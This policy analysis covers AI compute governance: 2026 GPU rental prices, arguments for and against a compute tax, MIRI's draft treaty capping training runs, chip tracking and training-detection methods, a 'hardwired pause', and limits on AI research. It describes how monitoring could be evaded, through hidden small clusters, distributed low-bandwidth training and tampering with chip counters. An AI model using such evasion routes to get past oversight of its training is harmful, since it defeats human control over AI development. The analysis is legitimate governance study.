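Compute became much more expensive in 2026 without any tax. Besides the 120% rise in B200 rents, rents for Nvidia's H200 rose 160% between January and late October, and rents for the older H100 rose 35%, according to Asianet Newsable. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had at the start of the year, although chips normally lose value as they age.

CNAS attributes the shortage mainly to manufacturers' caution. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom that followed ChatGPT, because earlier booms had left them with factories they couldn't fill. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. TSMC was running its 3-nanometre lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance.

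Prices rose unevenly. The B200 reached $6.11 an hour on the spot market on 30 May and fell to $4.22 by 21 June, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). Prices climbed again in the autumn, then weakened in November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises that article, reports that the B200's on-demand price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. It also quotes an executive who had seen rents on some multi-year contracts drop by 30–40%. SpaceX cut its prices for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 for smaller customers, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Even after these cuts, rents were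 well above their January level.

The labs seem to have protected training and cut back elsewhere. OpenAI scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free compute for its core services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours. In December, Musk asked to rent chips for running Grok so that SpaceX could use all the unrented capacity at its Colossus 2 site for training, according to IBTimes UK. CNAS lists smaller training runs and cuts to research among the ways a lab could cope, but its concrete example is Anthropic's usage limits.

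There is no clear sign that frontier training slowed down, and the labs kept releasing stronger models. But this is a weak test, because a 120% rise in price with fixed budgets and g = 10 implies a delay of about four months, which is too short to detect from release dates.

The shortage also differs from a tax. Prices rose because labs wanted more compute, and they got more. CNAS puts growth in AI compute production at more than threefold a year, and the planned 2026 capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion. High prices also encouraged manufacturers to expand. Under a tax, the government would collect the extra money, so manufacturers would have no such incentive.

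The shortage shows who gives up compute first when it becomes expensive. CNAS expects well-funded AI companies to absorb the higher prices, while academics risk losing access. Corporate customers are also sensitive to price. According to the German report on B200 prices, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. A tax on use might therefore slow frontier training by reducing the labs' revenue, but it would affect ordinary users first.

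### The economists' case against a compute tax

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) offers a framework for these taxes with two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus, so little of it reaches people as wages or consumption. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic.)

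In its first stage, the proposal would tax AI services when a person buys them, not chips or data centres. A token tax could work like a sales tax, with an exemption for businesses. The proposal compares taxing compute itself to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". In the second stage, taxing the resources that AI systems accumulate might become necessary, because taxes on wages and human consumption would not raise enough revenue.

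The technical paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explains why the stock is the wrong target in the first stage. If capital earns a return r, wears out at a rate δ, and the government taxes the net return at a rate τ, each dollar invested becomes

1 + (1 − τ)(r − δ)

dollars a year later. With a net return of 10% and a tax of 50%, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years instead of $2.59. The loss compounds, so people invest less. A constant tax on consumption takes the same share whether they spend the money now or in ten years, so it leaves that choice alone. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax, adjust the tax on labour to keep work equally attractive, and make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative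 earning power doesn't change over time.

They accept that some tax on capital is justified if a government cannot raise consumption taxes high enough. They also cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that when redistribution is costly, a tax on technologies that replace workers can steer companies towards technologies that help workers.

None of this settles whether a compute tax should be used against AGI, because the model includes no danger from building it and treats faster investment in AI as good for consumption. For the first stage, the paper's guidance on compute taxes even exempts AI development, which would leave every frontier training run untaxed.

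Albrecht relies on the same theory. He argues that compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a compute tax would raise costs at every later step of production. He adds that compute may benefit people who don't pay for it, in which case the right policy could be a subsidy, though he is wary of that argument too. But he accepts that the tax would slow automation, and that somebody who just wants less AI might find it sensible. He mostly disagrees with people who want the tax for revenue or fairness.

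*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that the tax would slow productivity growth, push investment abroad, do little to preserve the tax base, and address a mass unemployment problem that AI is unlikely to create. The points about the tax base and unemployment don't matter to somebody who wants to stop AGI, and the point about productivity is close to an admission that the tax would work. The serious objection is that development would move abroad, which ITIF expects to happen in places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Leahy and Alfour make a similar objection to a data centre ban.

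How serious that is depends on where the tax falls. A tax on chips at TSMC's factories would be much harder to avoid than one on American data centres, but Taiwan would have to collect it or let someone else do so. Irwin and colleagues suggest instead taxing tokens where people use them rather than where the model runs. That protects the revenue, but a lab could still train abroad and pay nothing until it sold tokens.

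The tax base is also hard to define. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that Kelly's bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. This doesn't measure processing, because a computer can perform a handful of operations on 10 kilobytes or many trillions. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports similar doubts about whether anyone can define a single token or robot. Albrecht expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies relabel their compute or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. A tax on FLOP in large data centres would avoid the worst of these problems, but it would need meters or audits.

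Critics of the free-market position reply that the tax system already favours AI. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and lists sales tax exemptions and fast write-offs for equipment among the policies that help pay for the boom. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that fast write-offs combined with deductible interest can turn the tax on debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Removing these advantages would make compute more expensive without a new tax. But if removing them raised the price by 10%, the formula gives a delay of only about two weeks at g = 10.

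Other replies are more about fairness. *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026) agrees that AI will erode taxes on wages, but objects to exempting AI capital from all taxation in the near term. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* proposes improving the taxation of capital income in general instead of singling out AI. Neither argument, even if correct, makes a compute tax more likely to prevent AGI.

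The tax argument relevant to AGI concerns harm to others. Economists generally accept that a tax on a harmful activity should equal the damage it does to people who have no say in it. ITEP, an American tax policy institute, includes taxing such harm among three broad ways Congress could tax AI. If frontier training carries even a small risk of catastrophe, the right tax could be enormous, and the production-efficiency argument would matter little. But nobody can measure that risk, and plausible estimates vary so widely that they would justify almost any rate.

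### More expensive compute can also mean less safety work

A high price for compute reduces everything developers do with it, including safety work. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model of this problem that its author built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. In the model, several competitors divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. The parameter θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance increases.

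A simplified version shows why a higher compute price can either raise or lower safety. Let safety equal the compute used for safety divided by performance to the power θ, and let performance be proportional to the compute used for it. If the price doubles and developers halve both kinds of compute, safety changes by a factor of 2^(θ − 1). At θ = 2 it doubles, because the weaker model is much easier to make safe. At θ = 0.5 it falls by 29%, because developers use half as much compute for safety and the weaker model is only slightly easier to make safe.

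In the full model, developers also take more risks when they are evenly matched, and a laggard close behind the leader may cut safety to catch up. Subsidising the leader is usually better for safety than subsidising a laggard. The summary doesn't discuss an American tax on American labs, but these results suggest that one could reduce safety by letting foreign rivals draw level. The summary concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that it would be better to make a discount depend on behaviour, such as passing a safety audit.

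### Price or quantity?

If a company thinks a training run has a 5% chance of giving it a business worth $2 trillion, the run is worth $100 billion to it. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.2 billion at November's rental price, so the price would have to rise more than eightyfold to deter the company. A competitor that puts the chance at 0.5% would give up after a rise of about eightfold. The government doesn't know what either company believes, so it can't know what price would stop them. It could easily choose one that ruins every university laboratory while the most optimistic lab keeps training.

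A quantity limit has the opposite weakness, because the government knows how much compute each run may use, if it can enforce the limit, but not how much useful work it is preventing. For a harm that grows gradually, such as pressure on the electricity grid, a tax is usually better because companies can decide which uses are worth the cost. If a single run could produce AGI, a limit is more reliable because the aim is to stop anyone from making that run.

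Zvi's tax on training runs falls between a cap and a flat tax on chips. If the rate rises steeply enough with the size of the run, it works like a cap that labs can exceed only by paying a very large tax. But the government would have to measure the compute in every large run, just as it would under a cap. A flat tax on chips needs little more than sales records, but a weather service would pay as much per chip as an AGI project. Unlike a cap, the flat tax also makes the experiments behind new methods more expensive. That advantage is uncertain, since expensive compute also gives labs a stronger reason to look for methods that use less of it.

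Raising the price of compute is least useful when the developer is a state. A defence ministry that pays a domestic compute tax sends the money to its own government's treasury, so the country is no poorer. If the ministry hires a private lab, the lab will add the tax to its bill. The government could also exempt the project.

An international tax would need the consent of the states most likely to attempt such a project. Zvi asks why China would agree to a prohibitive tax if it were unwilling to slow down, and adds that any tax haven refusing to collect it would have an extreme advantage in selling AI services. Irwin and colleagues propose a much milder tax, and they list the risk of a veto by AI superpowers among its problems.

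A tax on compute would cost a foreign government money only if someone else controlled its supply. An export fee on chips, one of the options Ramzanali lists, would impose that cost on a country that has to import them. But a government that sees AGI as a matter of national survival would pay almost any fee, so a fee high enough to stop it would amount to an export ban.

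## How would a cap on training runs be enforced?

Nobody outside a data centre can see how many operations a training run uses, so a government enforcing a cap has to track the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for doing this. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states, with a technical body to run inspections. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

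### What the draft treaty would prohibit

The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. No treaty could recall the downloaded copies, so the limit is meant to keep people from improving them much.

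Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft counts operations at whatever precision the developer uses, or the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher, so switching to lower-precision numbers wouldn't help a developer stay under the cap.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to give the technical body all their training code, supervised access to their data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese on-site inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. At November's rental price for B200s, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $12,000, so many university projects would need both approvals. The technical body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and would probably have to do so often.

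The cap is far below the compute used to train current models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Grok 4 took a hundred times as much as gpt-oss-120B. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those were B200s running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run took roughly 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap.

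People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a replacement for them with today's methods. MIRI set the cap this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

### Why sixteen chips?

To keep people from training large models in private, the draft requires any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, and eight B200s would exceed it.

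The limit makes a prohibited run impractically slow on unmonitored chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens these times to two years and about a week.

The limit on post-training is easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months on the slower assumption and in ten weeks on the faster one. So a group with a legal cluster could download an open-weight model and post-train it beyond the limit without an inspector noticing. The draft lets the technical body lower the chip limit to, say, eight, but that would only double the time needed.

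Larger clusters work much faster, but they are easier to find. The times below again assume 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, and the last column gives MIRI's judgement of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years | Challenging |
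| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 400 years | Starts to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 40 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 4 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months | Easy |

Someone with a thousand hidden chips could exceed the cap in a month, and MIRI isn't sure that anyone would find the chips. But matching Grok 4's training run would take those chips 40 years, so the treaty would be much better at preventing runs on the scale of today's frontier than at enforcing its cap.

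### Finding the chips that already exist

Members of the coalition would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared site, and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that a government couldn't explain missing chips by claiming they had failed.

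Owners could keep their chips. Owners of large data centres would leave them where they are and admit inspectors, while owners of small clusters might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Big sites are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires substations and transmission lines visible in satellite images. A thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts, so investigators would have to rely more on other evidence. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the declarations, interview technicians, pose as buyers on the black market and reward whistleblowers. Fithian adds that businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they lose a large deduction if they don't.

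These methods work best when a government is looking for chips that its own citizens have hidden, and less well when the government itself is hiding them. Smuggled chips may also have no accurate records. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If gathered in one place, even 100,000 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

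### Why new chips are easier to control

New AI chips depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, and other parts of the supply chain are also concentrated in a few companies or plants. A single German firm, Zeiss, makes the mirrors for ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Most AI chips use versions of one TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle, and two or three companies dominate that market.

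Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared data centre. A factory that didn't admit them would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade chips fairly freely with each other, but normally couldn't sell them to countries outside the treaty. Selling chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could import the machines, build up its own industry and then withdraw from the treaty. The treaty's council could also limit total chip production.

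Factories that make AI chips also make other products, such as phone processors. Inspectors could pick out the AI chips fairly easily, because they have much more high-bandwidth memory and large blocks of circuits for multiplying matrices. Going back to an older design wouldn't get round the checks because, as CNAS points out, Nvidia's older H200 still needs the same scarce manufacturing capacity as newer chips.

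This concentration may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports conflicting assessments of China's chip industry. Some analysts consider it generations behind in important areas such as lithography, while others think its chips are approaching recent Western designs. The paper also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry. China would have less reason to build a separate supply chain if a treaty included it, and more reason if a treaty excluded it.

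Controls on factories also do nothing about chips that have already shipped. Those chips would remain usable for years, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was training on them.

### Telling training from inference

The draft allows declared data centres to keep running existing models, so inspectors have to distinguish training from inference. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data so that every copy of the model gets the same changes to its weights. During inference the weights stay fixed, and different groups of chips can serve different users while exchanging much less data.

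Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work.

Even 95% accuracy would be far too low to enforce MIRI's cap. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, and a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would use only about 0.06% of that. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of permitted work, false alarms would far outnumber real violations. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would use more than half of the month's capacity and be much harder to disguise.

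Inspectors could instead make training impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables. This works against standard training methods, but newer ones need much less communication between chips. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the computers that trained one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes. An inspector who looks only at the chips' activity could also easily mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary inference while the model is generating answers.

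A third option is to make operators declare what every chip is doing, and to check a random sample of the declared work by rerunning it. If the results don't match, the declaration was false. Suppose a secret run takes up 0.06% of chip time. If each check covers a random slice of chip time and always exposes a false declaration, inspectors would need about 5,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the run. That sounds manageable for a company of OpenAI's size. The hard part is making reruns reliable without giving inspectors the company's code and its users' data. One proposal is to do the reruns on a neutral set of computers that both sides trust.

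### What works today

Ansari rates 20 technical and administrative methods by how close they are to use. The ones that already work rely mostly on inspections and ordinary business records, and the ones that would help a treaty most are generally the least developed. The table lists some of the methods.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites in person | Usable now | Needs a lot of staff |
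| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Miss chips that companies run on their own premises |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Usable now with cooperative operators | Unproven against deliberate evasion |
| A registry of chips | Needs engineering | Secure identification of each chip needs more work |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Needs engineering | A well-equipped cheat might fake the signals |
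| Replaying parts of a training run | Needs research | The procedures are immature |
| Metering operations inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches that require a renewed licence | Needs research | The owner can physically attack the chip |
| Cryptographic approval by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

Checking a chip's location by signal delay is one of the cheaper ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

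Metering inside the chip would help most in enforcing a cap, because it would count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chipmakers started today, inspectors couldn't rely on it until the early 2030s.

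The meters wouldn't have to withstand every attack. A state with a good laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be too expensive. Ansari argues that tampering only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in a similar way, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. The greater danger is that a government could build a back door into every chip during manufacture.

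AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the frontier labs, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. A large prohibited run at a known lab would involve many employees, so these inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it. They would also learn many of the lab's secrets, which neither government is likely to allow unless it believes the race has stopped.

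Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, is less optimistic. He tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. Inspectors inside known labs can't rule out a project somewhere else.

The draft treaty requires owners to turn off declared chips if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. The cap could therefore be enforced at declared sites even if verification technology is immature, but enforcing it could be extremely expensive. A government would be much more willing to sign if it could keep its existing AI services running.

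The rules also assume that running existing models is fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that these models could bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. AI now does most software development tasks, which makes the assumption much less safe. Monitoring what models do would be harder and more intrusive than checking that nobody is training new ones.

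### The hardwired pause

A training cap leaves a large stock of powerful chips under inspection, and a government could expel the inspectors. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days. *AI Breakout Time* suggests designing a pause around breakout time, the interval between leaving an agreement and building the prohibited system, as negotiators did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they decided against doing so because the chips are useful.

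The problem also gets worse over time, even while everybody obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a government that starts cheating later can reach the level where development stopped in less time. This matters especially for long pauses, such as a scenario in which the United States and China stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040.

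In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause". *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by three of them (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday), summarises the plan. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones.

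Optimising a chip for inference doesn't prevent it from training models, because training and inference both consist largely of multiplying matrices. *Mutable Inference* (2026) describes a design that trains on the same matrix units it uses for inference, during short gaps when they would otherwise be idle. The design needs some extra circuits for training, but the matrix units are unchanged. To make an inference-only chip, a manufacturer would therefore have to block training deliberately, and inspectors would have to check that the block couldn't be removed.

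The surest way to enforce a cap is probably to build the weights of one approved model permanently into the chip. Nobody can train a model whose weights they can't change. Chips designed for a single model already exist, but few companies want them because better models come out so quickly. A pause would largely remove that objection. But if somebody found a dangerous flaw in the model, its owner might have to replace the chips.

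Until the old chips were gone, the plan would still require governments to find them and check how people used them, much as MIRI's treaty would. In Nautilus, Fithian accepts that the tools for this are still in development but argues that they needn't be very precise. To advance the frontier, a cheat would have to divert more than 100,000 chips for months, and he says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. This is a good argument against a secret run on today's scale, but it has little bearing on runs close to MIRI's much lower cap.

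### Could it last ten years?

The article claims that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. That condition is very demanding. Eichengreen and colleagues write that going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Suppose the number is 300,000, and inspectors can find any undeclared cluster above a certain size. The pause becomes unsafe once better methods allow a smaller cluster to do the same work in the same time:

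years = ln(chips needed today ÷ smallest cluster inspectors can find) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | If inspectors find clusters of 10,000 | If inspectors find clusters of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| Twofold | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 1.4-fold | 10 years | 17 years |

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the pause would last three to five years, even if inspectors found every large cluster. To last ten years, the pause would have to greatly slow progress in training methods, or inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than anyone is now confident they could find.

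The pause might well slow that progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing new methods and couldn't legally try them at the scale of a frontier model. But companies could still use inference-only chips to run many copies of approved models, which could help look for more efficient ways to train. The Mint version of the article also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. If researchers used those chips to improve training methods, the preserves would shorten the pause.

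Using more compute for inference could also make existing models more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can sometimes match frontier models if its users have enough compute to sample many answers, let it reason for longer, or combine several copies. This matters a lot if an approved model is already close to AGI, but less if the pause only aims to prevent much larger models.

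The ten-year figure is therefore a reasonable target, but not a forecast of what the chip rules would achieve alone. As the three researchers state, it also assumes that the United States and China both want the pause and that a census finds nearly all the old chips.

### Would a cap push researchers into better methods?

A common objection to limiting compute is that researchers who used to work on scaling would instead look for ways to get more from the permitted compute. Methods would then improve faster, and the cap would fail sooner. For example, if the yearly gain rose from threefold to fourfold, the shortest estimate in the table would fall from 3.1 years to 2.5.

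One answer is to restrict the research as well, as Scher and colleagues propose for work on training general models more efficiently. Inspectors would enforce part of this restriction through the list of approved methods, because anyone using a new technique in a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to reveal it. But smaller runs would need no approval, and researchers could do a good deal of work below that limit.

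The other answer is that better methods depend partly on compute. A cap would prevent the large experiments that show whether an improvement found on a small model still works on a big one. Researchers would probably find more ways to improve small models but know less about which of them work at the frontier. Labs also already have strong financial reasons to look for better methods, so it isn't obvious that a cap would add much to the effort. Nobody has measured whether losing the large experiments would slow progress more than the extra talent would speed it up, so a government that relied on a cap without restricting research would take a considerable risk.

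## Can governments ban AI research and check that the ban is kept?

A government could probably end nearly all open research on general AI, because most of the people who do it work for a few well-known companies and wouldn't risk prison for it. Finding a dozen researchers with a dozen chips would be much harder, and so would finding a laboratory another government is hiding. American lawmakers would also have to write the ban so that it doesn't violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

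### Why add a research ban to a cap?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett helped write MIRI's draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues give three reasons why a cap would fail without them:

- Methods improve steadily. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough to train a dangerous model, and MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those, or should.
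- Methods sometimes improve suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by one estimate. Another such discovery could come without warning.
- Somebody could make a different approach to AI work. It might need far less compute than current methods, and a cap would then be nearly useless.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how far better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta used 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, while DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours on slower H800s. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's chief executive said that bans on chip shipments, not money, were the company's real problem, so the limits on compute did have some effect.

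### Where would the line fall?

MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across distant sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and could revise its decisions as the technology developed. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would stay legal, as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. AI Frontiers would also permit training that makes models harder to misuse or less likely to misbehave.

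These rules are easy to apply to a hospital that trains a model to read X-rays or a lab that wants to build a stronger language model, but harder to apply to projects like the following.

**FlashAttention**, a technique from 2022, computes one step of a transformer with less movement of data in and out of memory. The result is mathematically the same and the number of operations hardly changes, so it wouldn't help a developer stay under a training cap. But it lets the same chips finish sooner, which would help someone training in secret on 16 chips. It also makes permitted models cheaper to run. Whether the draft restricts such work depends on whether "computational resources" means operations or hours of chip time.

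Anthropic developed constitutional AI to make models less harmful by training them to revise their answers according to written principles. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) mentions it among methods that make a model more useful without making its initial training more efficient. Under AI Frontiers' approach, inspectors would test the model before and after this training, and allow it if safety improved without a large gain in capability. That rule is sensible, but inspectors could apply it only after the researchers had done the work.

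Suppose a company trains a model to write programs along with mathematical proofs that they work correctly. AI Frontiers lists this as a field that governments could exempt from the ban, since such programs would be harder to hack. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. Training the company's model would almost certainly break that limit.

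Even people who want a ban would disagree about which ordinary projects it should cover, and officials would have to decide many cases individually. Scher proposes that researchers submit their plans in advance, which would at least prevent accidental violations, but he accepts that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

### How much compute does research need?

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued in 2023 that violations would be nearly impossible for a government to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get. This argument is much more convincing for research than for the largest training runs, where it no longer convinces because they take more than 100,000 chips.

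Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. Researchers could have developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of operations, though some of these still needed many chips for a short time. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in just over a day at 40% utilisation.

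MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could have made at least half of these discoveries without breaking its rules on chips. Only the research ban would have made that work illegal.

These figures understate how much compute the discoveries took. They leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method works in large models. They also exclude the leading labs' secret methods and all post-training improvements. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, some 60 times what the treaty allows outside monitored sites. Research that needed so many chips would be much easier to find. But researchers may be using more chips only because they have more.

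Gundlach and colleagues give a better reason to think that a small secret project would struggle. An earlier study estimated that new methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with old and new methods, added estimates from other studies, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help large models more than small ones, so a small project would benefit less from them. For example, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times.

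The other big gain came from better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it trains on. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A researcher testing a method on 16 chips might discard it as barely useful, even if it would have been a breakthrough on 10,000.

The extrapolation is long because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models became common. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another possible explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger models. Under a cap, they would look for methods that suit small models, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

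The two sets of results are still compatible, because coming up with a good idea takes far fewer chips than using it in a large model. Scher therefore thinks it is especially valuable to check every training run at declared data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret team would want to use its discoveries on the biggest clusters available, most of which would have inspectors.

### How many people would a government have to watch?

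The number of people who can advance the frontier depends on how much skill is necessary. Scher and colleagues collect several figures:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

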